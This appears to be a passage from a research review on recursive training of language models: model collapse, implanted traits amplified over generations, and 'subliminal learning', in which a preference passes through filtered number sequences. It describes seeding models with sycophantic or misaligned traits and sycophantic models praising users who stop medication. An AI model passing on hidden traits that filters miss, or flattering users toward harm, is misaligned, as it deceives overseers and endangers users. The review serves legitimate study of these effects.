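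Chance alone can eliminate a rare word, even when the models have no biases. Suppose a word occurs three times in 50,000 passages. A model that learns this frequency exactly and writes 50,000 new passages will use the word three times on average, but it might use it once or five times. There is a 5 per cent chance that it won't use the word at all, in which case no later model can learn it.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly such losses build up. Their result is easiest to follow for a single occurrence of the word. Let s(k) be the chance that this occurrence still has "descendants" after k generations. Then s(0) is 1, and:

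s(k + 1) = 1 − e^(−s(k))

This gives 0.63 after one generation, 0.47 after two and 0.16 after ten. A word that starts with c occurrences vanishes by generation k only if all c lines die out, which has probability (1 − s(k))^c.

| Occurrences at the start | Chance of vanishing within ten generations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.6% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its frequency in the original text.

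Chance does not change a word's average count across all chains. The three-occurrence word survives in 40 per cent of chains and occurs about 7.4 times on average in those, so the average over all chains is still three. A pull moves the average. If every model writes a certain word 20 per cent less often than it read it, the word falls from 3,000 occurrences to about 320 in ten generations, while chance alone would normally leave it between 2,650 and 3,350.

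The early loss of rare items is therefore not evidence of a prior's influence. *Words as alleles* (2010) makes a similar point about human languages, that a model with no selection among words can account for the link between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction. Better evidence of a prior's influence would be that common items also change, or that separate runs all change in the same direction.

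Shumailov and colleagues' experiment does not isolate the effect of chance either. OPT-125m generated its text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and normally makes no random draws. Beam search favours common content in every generation, whatever the sample size.

### The experiment

*AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*, a letter published in *Nature* in September 2024, had already connected collapse with iterated learning. Guo and colleagues derived specific predictions from this idea and tested them on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

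The first generation trained on 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each trained model then continued 50,000 short prompts, and its continuations became the training text for the next generation. Every generation started from the same base model, so this was a reset chain. The researchers ran each version five times.

The main measure was systematicity, the correlation between how similar sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in form. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse handed a cup to the patient" describe the same kind of event in the same sentence pattern. The correlation is high if most pairs of sentences with similar meanings also have similar patterns. Samples of human writing scored 0.43.

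The experiment also varied which text the next generation received. In one version, the next model received all the text. In another, it received a random 70 per cent. In a third, it received the 70 per cent that LLaMA-2-13B graded highest. The grades depended on whether LLaMA-2-13B could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage's statements fitted together, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

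| Generation | Systematicity, no filter | Systematicity, quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

These figures are for LLaMA-2, and Mistral's followed the same pattern. With the random filter, systematicity ended at 0.33, which was not significantly different from the result with no filter. Both filters removed the same number of passages, so the quality filter's benefit came from which passages it removed.

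Even with the quality filter, the text moved away from human writing. Systematicity ended above the human level, and the number of different words fell from about 28,400 to 22,800. Without the filter, it fell to 14,200.

### The parallel with human chains

Guo and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between ease of learning and the need to communicate, which Kirby and colleagues found in people. Learning from a limited body of text pushes the models to simplify their language, and the quality filter stands in for the need to be understood. Without the filter, simplification should first make the language more orderly and then remove too much of it, which would explain the rise and fall.

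Another possible explanation for the rise is that the first few generations only cleaned up messy internet text. To rule this out, the researchers started another chain from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Its systematicity rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by the third generation, then fell to 0.33. They take the rise as proof that the chain was creating order and not only removing noise. But the rise was only 0.02, while the five runs of the original chain differed by up to 0.04 at generation 10, so the later fall is much better established.

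The filter is also an imperfect substitute for communication. A model that grades finished passages has no exchange with their writer, unlike the players in Kirby and colleagues' game. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is not a dialogue partner. It works more like the researchers in the earlier experiment, who removed ambiguous words without telling the participants.

A grader also adds information to the chain from its own training. LLaMA-2-13B was trained on human text and is larger than the models it graded, so its choices could draw the chain towards human standards of good writing. The grader's size does not seem to be essential, because Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model from another family, held systematicity at 0.47. But Flan-T5-XL was also trained on human text, so either grader could have been an outside source of information, which the theorem excludes.

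Guo and colleagues claim only that self-training is similar in structure to iterated learning. They leave open whether fine-tuning resembles the Bayesian learning that the theorem assumes.

### Does the chain end at the model's prior?

All five unfiltered LLaMA-2 runs ended with systematicity between 0.29 and 0.33, and in every run the share of verb forms that followed the regular pattern rose from 0.62 to between 0.85 and 0.89. Chance would have sent the runs in different directions, so some consistent pressure was clearly shaping the text. The ordinary text and the artificial text also ended close together, at 0.31 and 0.33, as one would expect of a chain whose outcome does not depend on its starting point.

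Guo and colleagues suggest reading this common end point as the model's implicit prior. They infer the prior from the chains themselves, as Reali and Griffiths did for invented names. Researchers could fairly easily measure it independently by scoring the unmodified base model's writing on the same prompts. If the chain does end at the prior, its text should match that writing.

The two might not match. LLaMA-2 and Mistral learned mainly from human writing, so a base model's prose should probably score closer to the human 0.43 than to 0.31. By generation 10 the chain had also produced "goed" and "swimmed", which people seldom write and to which a model trained on human text presumably assigns a very low probability. A general preference for regular verbs might produce these forms anyway, but it would have to outweigh the many examples of "went" in the training text.

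The generation settings could account for part of the pull. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.8, which makes probable tokens more probable. If the training text uses the rarer of two interchangeable words 10 per cent of the time, a model that learns this exactly will write the rarer word only 6 per cent of the time at that temperature. The next model learns 6 per cent, and the temperature lowers this to 3 per cent. Top-p sampling then limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together cover 95 per cent of the probability. The more common word now covers 97 per cent alone, so the rarer one disappears in the second generation, even though both models learned the frequencies in their training text exactly.

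Real models do not learn proportions so precisely, and every fresh copy of the base model already knows the rarer word, so the actual loss should be slower. Still, systematicity at generation 10 rose with temperature, from 0.24 at 0.5 to 0.31 at 0.8 and 0.37 at 1.0. Guo and colleagues treat a lower temperature as a narrower bottleneck that speeds up the approach to the prior, but it may also change where the chain ends.

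Ten generations were too few for the chain to settle. Systematicity was still falling by more than 0.02 per generation at the end. The researchers' estimates differ on when the chain would be almost settled, with one putting it at generation 17 and another at generation 25 to 30.

### What disappeared first

Guo and colleagues tracked 50 grammatical constructions and divided them into four groups by frequency. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when a text spreads its choices over many options. After ten generations without a filter, the rarest group kept 32 per cent of its original variety and the most common group kept 88 per cent. The program that identified constructions made more mistakes on rare ones, but correcting for this raises the rarest group's figure only to about 39 per cent.

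They also recorded how long each construction kept more than half of its original value on this measure.

| Type of construction | Example | Average generations |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | "Who could object to that?" as a rhetorical question | 3.1 |
| Pragmatic | "It was Anna who called" | 4.2 |
| Morphological | "The letter was sent" | 6.1 |
| Basic syntax | "Anna called Tom" | 8.7 |

The constructions at the top of the table depend most on context. "It was Anna who called" makes sense when someone thought it was Tom, whereas "Anna called Tom" fits almost anywhere. Guo and colleagues suggest that language models are better at grammatical form than at using language for a purpose, and therefore lose these constructions first. But these constructions are also rare. Frequency correlated with survival at 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation. To find out whether dependence on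 context matters separately, researchers would have to compare equally common constructions.

Rare irregular verb forms disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" largely survived until the tenth. Over the whole chain, irregular forms in English declined by 43 per cent. German and Turkish also became more regular.

Guo and colleagues report that this order of loss closely matches human data, with an R² of 0.94, but that figure measures how well a simple curve fits the models' results, not how well the models match people. The human data come from Morgan and Levy's *Frequency-Dependent Regularization in Iterated Learning* (2016), which examined word order in 594 English pairs in Google Books. "Bread and butter" outnumbers "butter and bread" by 99 to 1, while "radio and television" leads "television and radio" by only 63 to 37. In general, the more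 common the pair, the more fixed its order. In Guo and colleagues' chains, however, the common constructions kept the most variety, so the two patterns are not the same phenomenon.

Morgan and Levy's simulations are more useful for understanding the cause. Their chains of Bayesian learners reproduced the pattern in the word pairs only when each simulated speaker slightly exaggerated its preferred order. With few examples per generation, the prior still dominated, but with many examples the exaggeration built up from one speaker to the next. A temperature below 1 exaggerates a model's preferences in much the same way, which is another reason not to attribute the end point to the prior alone.

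### Would minority moral views go the same way?

Guo and colleagues did not measure opinions, so any conclusion about values is an inference from their findings on grammar. Others have made a similar inference about culture. Shumailov and colleagues point out that improbable events often matter to marginalised groups. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that such communities may suffer collapse earlier and more severely because they are underrepresented in training data. In *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), Vanmassenhove describes machine translation systems that stopped producing "présidentes", the French word for female presidents, after training repeatedly on their own output. Vanmassenhove argues that identities and stories can vanish along with such forms.

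Unlike a word, a moral view can be expressed in many ways, so it can survive the loss of any particular sentence. If 30 of the 50,000 passages argue that keeping pets is wrong, the calculation above gives that view a better than 99 per cent chance of lasting ten generations if sampling is the only influence. Chance is a serious threat only to views that hardly appear in the text, and what happens to the others depends on the pull.

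The pull towards the base model's prior can favour a minority view. If most of the starting text defends hitting children as a punishment, but the base model is strongly inclined to condemn it, a chain that moves towards that prior would spread the condemnation. Views are most at risk when they are rare in the starting text and the model is unlikely to produce them unprompted. This is probably true of many minority views, because a base model's inclinations come largely from how often each view appeared in its pretraining data.

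Dependence on context may also have an effect of its own. A writer can replace a rhetorical question with a plain statement, and a model can discuss animals for many pages without objecting to pets. If each generation trains only on what the previous one happened to write, views that come up mainly when someone asks about them will be scarce in the training text. If context does have this effect, such views could be lost in the same way as constructions that need a particular setting.

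A view can disappear from a model's writing while the model still knows it. Guo and colleagues measured only the writing, by counting constructions in generated text. In a reset chain, each generation starts from a new copy of the base model, which has everything it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning that copy on text that never mentions a view may leave it able to explain the view on request. If developers instead pretrained a new model from scratch on the chain's output, it would probably be less able to do so.

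Just counting the answers that support a view would also be a risky way to track it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) ran chains of image models on pictures of clothes and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Random noise added between rounds had pushed other items into the category and dispersed the typical bags. Similarly, the number of answers that object to keeping pets could hold steady while vague expressions of unease replaced the strongest arguments for that view.

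## Implanted traits over repeated fine-tuning

Researchers can more easily tell whether a trait grows from one model to the next when they know which trait the first model has. Roe and colleagues therefore implanted traits in language models, then had each model write the training data for its successor. Most traits held steady or faded. The paper's title calls repeated fine-tuning "mostly idempotent", a mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated. The main exception was preference optimisation in a continued chain, where traits grew reliably.

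### Seven traits and three kinds of training

| Trait | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Praises a user's plan to replace all their books with rocks |
| Misalignment | Recommends putting an entire bonus into one start-up |
| Misanthropy | Argues that love is irrational and that humans will die of their emotions |
| Hopelessness | Declines to suggest a morning routine and calls itself less reliable than a coin flip |
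| Lucky | Promises that a "golden thread" will guide the user |
| Bliss | Tells a lonely user that "the Spiral sees all" |
| NVIDIA bear | Warns against buying shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA |

To implant a trait, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples that a language model had written. This produced the seeded model, the first in each chain. The right number of examples was hard to find. For hopelessness, 14 examples had only a slight effect, 16 produced a moderate level of the trait and 18 produced a very high level. In an online summary, Roe and colleagues explain that they chose extreme examples because traits had not grown in more realistic set-ups.

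They then trained later generations in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Each model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and the next model trained to reproduce those answers. The models were Qwen3-4B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.
- **Document fine-tuning.** Each model wrote free-form documents from openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition." These documents stood in for the web text that developers use in pretraining.
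- **DPO.** In each pair of answers, the chosen one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model.

The first two methods normally used reset chains, while the main DPO experiment used a continued chain.

Each generation answered 12 questions per trait that could bring out the trait without asking for it. For instance, "I found twenty dollars on the sidewalk today" could lead to a remark about luck. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer for the trait and for coherence.

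A run counted as amplification if the trait score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's score. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the random variation in the scores. The rule is generous in that a single high score late in the run is enough. But a run whose seeded model scores above 85 can't count as amplification, because the scale ends at 100.

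### Traits that hold or fade

Only 12 of the 270 document chains met the threshold: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. Small differences in the amount of data could change the outcome. In Qwen3-32B, for example, bliss and misalignment grew in some chains when each generation trained on 30 documents, but held steady or faded with 50.

Supervised fine-tuning was similarly sensitive. When Roe and colleagues seeded Qwen3-4B with 24 examples of the lucky trait, the trait grew in chains that passed on 30 or 40 answers per generation. With 26 examples, it had almost disappeared by the sixth generation.

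Training on more data preserved traits but did not strengthen them. Bliss stayed near its starting level when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in longer runs it lasted for at least 20 generations.

Roe and colleagues find this reassuring, because new generations don't reliably show a trait more strongly than the previous one did. It is less reassuring for a developer who wants a trait to disappear, because someone could implant the trait once and 20 later models could inherit it without further effort.

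### Repeating the cases of growth

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a program, such as which words a model samples. Roe and colleagues took settings in which supervised fine-tuning had made a trait grow and repeated each one ten times with new random seeds. They first kept the original seeded model. The trait grew in none of the ten repeats of one lucky setting and in five of the ten repeats of one sycophancy setting. They then retrained the seeded model as well. The table combines all the settings they repeated.

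| Trait | Grew again from the same seeded model | Grew again from a retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, reset chain | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued chain | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Some decline was likely, because the researchers repeated only settings in which a trait had already grown. In a large set of noisy runs, a few will cross any threshold by chance, and most of those will not cross it again. Chance is a less plausible explanation for hopelessness, which grew again in more than half of the repeats from the original seeded models, so something about those models must have favoured its growth.

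The last column makes growth look more fragile than it is. Two extra examples could decide whether a model became hopeless, so with a new random seed, the seeded model often hardly acquired the trait. Roe and colleagues say this is why those chains stayed flat. The near-total absence of growth therefore mainly shows that implanting a trait with so few examples is unreliable.

Reusing random seeds can also create a feedback loop. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied software that gave every prompt in a batch the same random draws and reused those draws in every generation. By chance, the draws favoured certain phrases. Training made those phrases more probable, and the same draws then favoured them again. In a reset chain of the small model StableLM-2-1.6B, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When the shared seed changed with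 each generation, the proportion fell only to 0.95. Liu and Han did not study traits, but a phrase that spread this way could look like a growing trait if it sounded hopeless or superstitious.

### Growth under preference optimisation

With DPO in a continued chain, growth no longer depended on an unusual setting. The lucky trait grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs of answers per generation. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly changed. The seeding step had little visible effect, because the early models scored close to the initial model and most of the increase came later.

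Keeping the weights from one generation to the next was not enough to produce this growth. Document fine-tuning in a continued chain produced no clear cases, and supervised fine-tuning did not reproduce the pattern either. Hopelessness sometimes grew in continued chains with supervised fine-tuning, but it also grew in reset chains.

The results differ because a model trained to imitate its own answers already gives such answers, so on average the training pushes it in no particular direction. DPO, however, pushes it towards the latest model's answers and away from the initial model's. If the latest model mentions luck slightly more often, the next one learns to mention it more often still. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back, since that model usually showed the trait less than its successor.

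When Roe and colleagues restarted from the initial model in each generation, most of the growth disappeared. The mathematics of DPO suggests that this depends on keeping the training short. Suppose every answer is either lucky or ordinary. Let R be the odds of a lucky answer from the latest model, divided by the odds from the initial model. If each round had unlimited pairs and trained until it fitted them perfectly, the next model's R would be:

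- R^(1/β) in a reset chain
- R^(1 + 1/β) in a continued chain

β (beta) controls how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. Roe and colleagues used values from 0.025 to 0.4. With β at 0.1, an R of 1.1 would rise to 2.6 in a reset chain and 2.9 in a continued one, so the trait would grow quickly in both.

The actual training stopped far short of this. In the main experiment, each model was trained on 40 to 160 pairs, once each, at a low learning rate, which kept each change to the weights small. Training could therefore change each generation only slightly, and these changes add up only in a continued chain.

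Heavier training produced some growth in a reset chain, but only with a large set of pairs and a learning rate that did not fall during training. The growth stopped after the second generation. Higher learning rates mostly made the models incoherent. Restarting therefore worked well in these experiments, but it might work less well for a developer who trains for longer on more pairs. Roe and colleagues also doubt that developers would restart every time, because restarting would discard the improvements from earlier rounds.

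The DPO experiment also assumes that someone prefers the latest model's answer every time. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who like a trait such as flattery, or who come to like it as they use the model. They acknowledge that users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme. The experiment shows what steady pressure in one direction can do, but it does not show whether real users would apply that pressure.

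### The cost in coherence

Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew stronger. In one supervised chain, the score for the "lucky" trait approached its maximum while the answers turned into strings of clover and sparkle emojis. Llama-3.3-70B's hopeless answers became repeated apologies, and Qwen3-4B sometimes just repeated the user's question. In the document chains, misaligned answers stayed roughly grammatical but became short and repetitive.

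A page of clovers may deserve a high score for luck, but it is not evidence that the model believes more strongly in luck or would act on that belief. Some of the recorded growth in trait scores is better described as a collapse into text that the scoring model associates with the trait.

Roe and colleagues suggest that the loss of coherence offers some protection, since nobody would want to use a model that answers in emojis. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because some sycophantic models kept writing fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. Their answers had become formulaic, but a user who wanted approval might not notice.

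DPO also damaged coherence less than the other methods did. In most runs where the lucky trait grew, coherence scores stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues also estimated how many plausible next words the models were choosing between. This number initially rose along with the trait, so the models were not just settling on a few stock phrases. It fell sharply in the three runs that lost most of their coherence, all of which combined many pairs with a low β. Even so, they doubt that a developer would release the most blissful models, because those models' answers were so unusual.

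### Why an implanted trait should fade

These results are consistent with the claim by Ren and colleagues that iterated learning must amplify bias, because that claim concerns only biases in the shared prior. In a reset chain, the shared prior is that of the initial model, which showed little sign of most of these traits.

If the learners behave like sampling learners, the theorem by Griffiths and Kalish therefore predicts that an implanted trait will eventually fade to the level the prior favours, however strong it was at first.

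The speed of this return depends on how much data each generation receives. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, calculated it for learners who estimate a quantity on a continuous scale. If the first value lies some distance from the average of the prior, the share of that distance that remains after n generations is, on average:

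(m / (m + k))^n

Here m is the number of examples per generation, and k is the number of examples that would carry as much weight as the prior. The value of k for a language model's traits is unknown. The table uses an assumed value of 10.

| Examples per generation | Share left after 5 generations | Share left after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 250 | 82% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 82% |

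People show the same pattern. Griffiths and colleagues started 15 chains of participants with a falling line, although people usually expect a rising one. All five chains in which each participant saw only four examples switched to a rising line within ten generations. Of the ten chains in which each participant saw 40 examples, only four switched within 11 generations.

A trait that seems permanent may therefore be fading too slowly to notice. Suppose the initial model scores 10 for bliss and the seeded model scores 60. With 1,000 answers per generation, the formula above gives a score of about 51 after 20 generations. This nine-point fall is smaller than the 15-point change Roe and colleagues required to count growth. Their 20-generation runs cannot show whether bliss would last indefinitely or disappear after a few hundred generations.

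A single chain can also move away from the prior for a while, and these moves should be larger when each generation sees few examples. Chance could therefore explain some of the growth that appeared with 30 documents and disappeared with 50.

It does not explain hopelessness so easily. The trait initially scored about 2 in Qwen3-4B and 4.5 in Llama-3.3-70B, yet it rose above 80 in some chains, and often did so again when the researchers repeated them. The chains may have been converging on repetition rather than hopelessness. Once a model has written a few responses that repeat an apology over and over, the next model can learn the pattern from very little data, much as Kirby's participants could easily learn a language with only two words. A trait that the initial model rarely shows could then spread because it comes with a pattern that is easy to learn.

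### Biases the initial model already had

Roe and colleagues' reset chains show what happens to a trait that the initial model mostly lacks. The researchers mostly did not test whether a model's own biases grow. Such a test would skip the seeding step and compare later generations with the unmodified model.

Some of the repeats came close to such a test by accident. Before any training, the two models in the supervised experiments scored between 20 and 23 for sycophancy. When Roe and colleagues retrained the seeded models for this trait, many stayed near that level, and none of the 40 chains that followed met the threshold for growth. This is weak evidence against a general tendency for existing biases to grow. But a score of about 20 means the models were not very sycophantic to begin with, so Ren and colleagues' theory would not necessarily predict growth.

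Some biases that models already had have grown over repeated training. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on its own news articles. The share of articles that a classifier labelled right-leaning rose from 47 per cent before training to 68 per cent by the sixth synthetic generation. The first round of training had already raised the share to 54 per cent, even though it used a balanced set of human articles. Centrist articles were the most common at the start, at 48 per cent, but fell to about 35 per cent, so a chain does not necessarily amplify a model's most common leaning.

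Wang and colleagues also had GPT-2 write without random sampling, which could exaggerate a slight preference in the same way as a low temperature.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) directly compared reset and continued chains, using the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and biographies of people in 28 professions. Their main measure was a gap score, which is higher when the model recognises a profession more reliably for one gender than for the other, for example if it identifies nurses more often when they are women. The gap was 10.3 in the original model and rose to 13.2 after training on human biographies.

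The model then wrote new biographies, either by completing the openings of human biographies or by writing whole biographies after seeing three examples.

| Chain | Method | Gap after 1 round | Gap after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Completing openings | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Reset | Writing from examples | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Continued | Completing openings | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Continued | Writing from examples | 16.4 | 13.5 |

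In all four cases, the gap ended higher than it had been after training on human biographies, though only slightly in the last. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows in both kinds of chain, and more strongly and steadily in continued ones. Their figures support this for the biographies with human openings. When the model wrote from examples, the gap in the continued chain peaked at 18.8 after two rounds and then fell. By the fifth round, that model scored about 25 per cent on a four-choice knowledge test, no better than guessing, so its smaller gap may be due to a general loss of ability.

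The reset chains are the more interesting comparison with the results on implanted traits. Their gap stayed well above the original model's 10.3 and did not return to it, but much of the increase came in the first round. With human openings, the gap then moved between about 14 and 18 without a clear trend, which looks more like a single jump than a bias that grows with each round. The first round on human biographies had also widened the gap, so some of the later increase may come from training on biographies, regardless of who wrote them.

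## A preference passed on through number sequences

In the chains that Roe and colleagues built, a reader could see each trait in the training text. A model can also acquire a trait from text that never mentions it. Suppose a developer tells one model that it loves owls and has it continue lists of random numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers may name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

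### From numbers to a favourite animal

One model, the teacher, writes number sequences, and another, the student, trains on them. Both normally start as copies of the same model. The teacher receives a system prompt about its favourite animal, followed by requests to extend short lists such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711". A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers. The student trains on the remaining replies, usually about 10,000, and never sees the system prompt.

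*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected that the filter had missed some references to the trait, as she told Scientific American. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell which ones went with a trait better than chance. Hickok's objection is stronger for a related method, in which the teacher answers everyday questions in ordinary prose and a filter removes every reference to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work found that such answers keep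 subtle traces of the preference, which human readers can often identify.

### Why copying numbers can change a preference

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for a teacher and student that start with the same weights. A model with only two weights, u and v, illustrates the argument. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for owls depends only on u, and the number it writes is 2u + v. Training on owls raises the teacher's u to 1, so its number rises from 0 to 2.

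The student's number is still 0, which is too low. Gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to its effect on the number, for example u by 0.4 and v by 0.2. The student's preference for owls rises along with u, even though the student trained only on the number.

In general, let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be the table of how much each weight affects each output. A small training step of size η, which reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, changes the student's weights by η JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

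Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step cannot take the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. If the two models had different starting weights, u might affect the preference for owls in the teacher and something else in the student, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The guarantee is also limited to small steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers the student's first step near the shared starting point, and that later steps may go in a different direction if the teacher has moved far from it. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to teachers that train for many steps. They found that part of the pull persists, mixed with other effects whose direction is not guaranteed.

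When a teacher's preference comes only from a system prompt, its transmission needs a further explanation, because the teacher's weights have not changed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Removing this vector from the prompted teacher nearly stopped its numbers from transmitting the preference, and adding it to a model without the prompt caused that model's numbers to transmit it.

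The students learned a similar vector. Blank and colleagues could also predict which animal preferences the students would acquire. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not pick up those preferences.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues turned this single step into a reset chain. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 answers that named the owl, then had it write 30,000 number lists. They passed only the replies made of digits and punctuation to the next generation. They ran three chains for ten generations and asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each.

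The researchers also measured the preference in the models' activations, which fine-tuning on owls shifts in a certain direction. For each chain, they worked out that direction from the other two chains' teachers, then measured how far each student had moved along it.

| Measure | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls, default system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
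| Answers that mention owls, no system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Internal trace, as a share of the teacher's | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The figures for the internal trace are for the default system prompt. Most of the loss came in the first generation, when the training data changed from sentences about owls to numbers. The loss was much smaller in each of the nine later steps, which all used numbers.

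The students probably mentioned owls only with the default prompt because they had trained with it. Nief and colleagues found the same dependence in single-step experiments. Their best Qwen students named wolves in 50 per cent of answers with the default prompt and about 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training. In experiments on cats and eagles, the preference had become tied to the word "Qwen" in that prompt, which appeared in every training example. Switching on the trained changes only where the model read that word restored most of the effect.

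In Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students, the internal trace was about 30 per cent as strong without the prompt as with it. Students in another chain also had a positive reading but never acquired the behaviour, so a positive reading does not prove a preference for owls. Steering gives better evidence. When the researchers added the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model to the original model's activations, the original model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of answers without any system prompt. The same procedure with a model from an owl-free control chain produced no mentions of owls.

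Counting a model's answers can miss a trait even when the prompt is the same. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) followed a student as it trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. The probability the student gave to "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but for about a thousand steps it almost never named cats, because the sampling settings excluded words whose probability was below a cut-off. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) could identify nearly every student's trait from its weights, including traits that did not show up in the test images.

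### Slow decay or a permanent floor

If a chain returned to its prior at a steady rate, the trace would lose the same proportion in every generation. In the chains by Vo and colleagues, the losses shrank instead. The trace kept about 95.5 per cent of its value per generation up to the fifth, and 98.5 per cent after that. A power law describes this pattern closely, with k as the generation number:

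trace ∝ k^(−0.11)

Each doubling of k lowers the trace by about 7 per cent. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three almost exactly. If the curve continued to hold, the trace would still be at 45 per cent of the teacher's value in generation 100. A steady loss of 1.5 per cent per generation after the tenth would instead leave about 15 per cent.

Such a curve could appear if some parts of the preference fade quickly and others slowly. The average loss would shrink as the fast-fading parts disappeared and the more durable ones remained.

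The proportion of answers that mention owls is too noisy to follow any particular curve. Vo and colleagues fitted two, one that falls to zero and one that levels off at 23 per cent. Extending both curves shows why ten generations are too few to choose between them.

| Generation | Steady decay to zero | Decay to a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 25% |
| 20 | 9% | 23% |
| 30 | 3% | 23% |

The observed figure in generation ten was 21.1 per cent of 180 answers, and chance alone could shift that by six points either way. By generation 20, the curves would be far enough apart to distinguish with 180 answers.

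Owls never appeared in the original model's answers, so according to the theorem they should eventually almost disappear from the answers of a chain of sampling learners. If they permanently remained well above that level, the theorem would not describe these chains. The argument from shared starting weights doesn't show which will happen, because it rules out a step away from the teacher but not the loss of some of the preference at each step of the chain.

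The results may also be unusually favourable to the trait. Vo and colleagues chose one random seed in advance, and two others because the teachers trained with them gave many replies that passed the filter. Eight teachers trained the same way with different seeds all named owls in every answer, but the share of their number lists that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In a fourth chain, the teacher replied mostly in words, so the first student had little to train on and did not acquire the preference. All the chains used the same model and the same harmless trait.

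### Does it depend on low-rank training?

Vo and colleagues trained their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a correction made by multiplying two narrow matrices. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million values, but a correction of rank 8 requires training only 64,000. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have.

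Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and vanished under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training, but took this as a clue to the mechanism, since a steering vector is a simple change that a low-rank correction can easily make.

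Nief and colleagues' comparison between ranks was flawed because they used one learning rate throughout, although under their settings lower ranks need larger ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats in 87 per cent of answers and a fully fine-tuned one in 3 per cent. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly.

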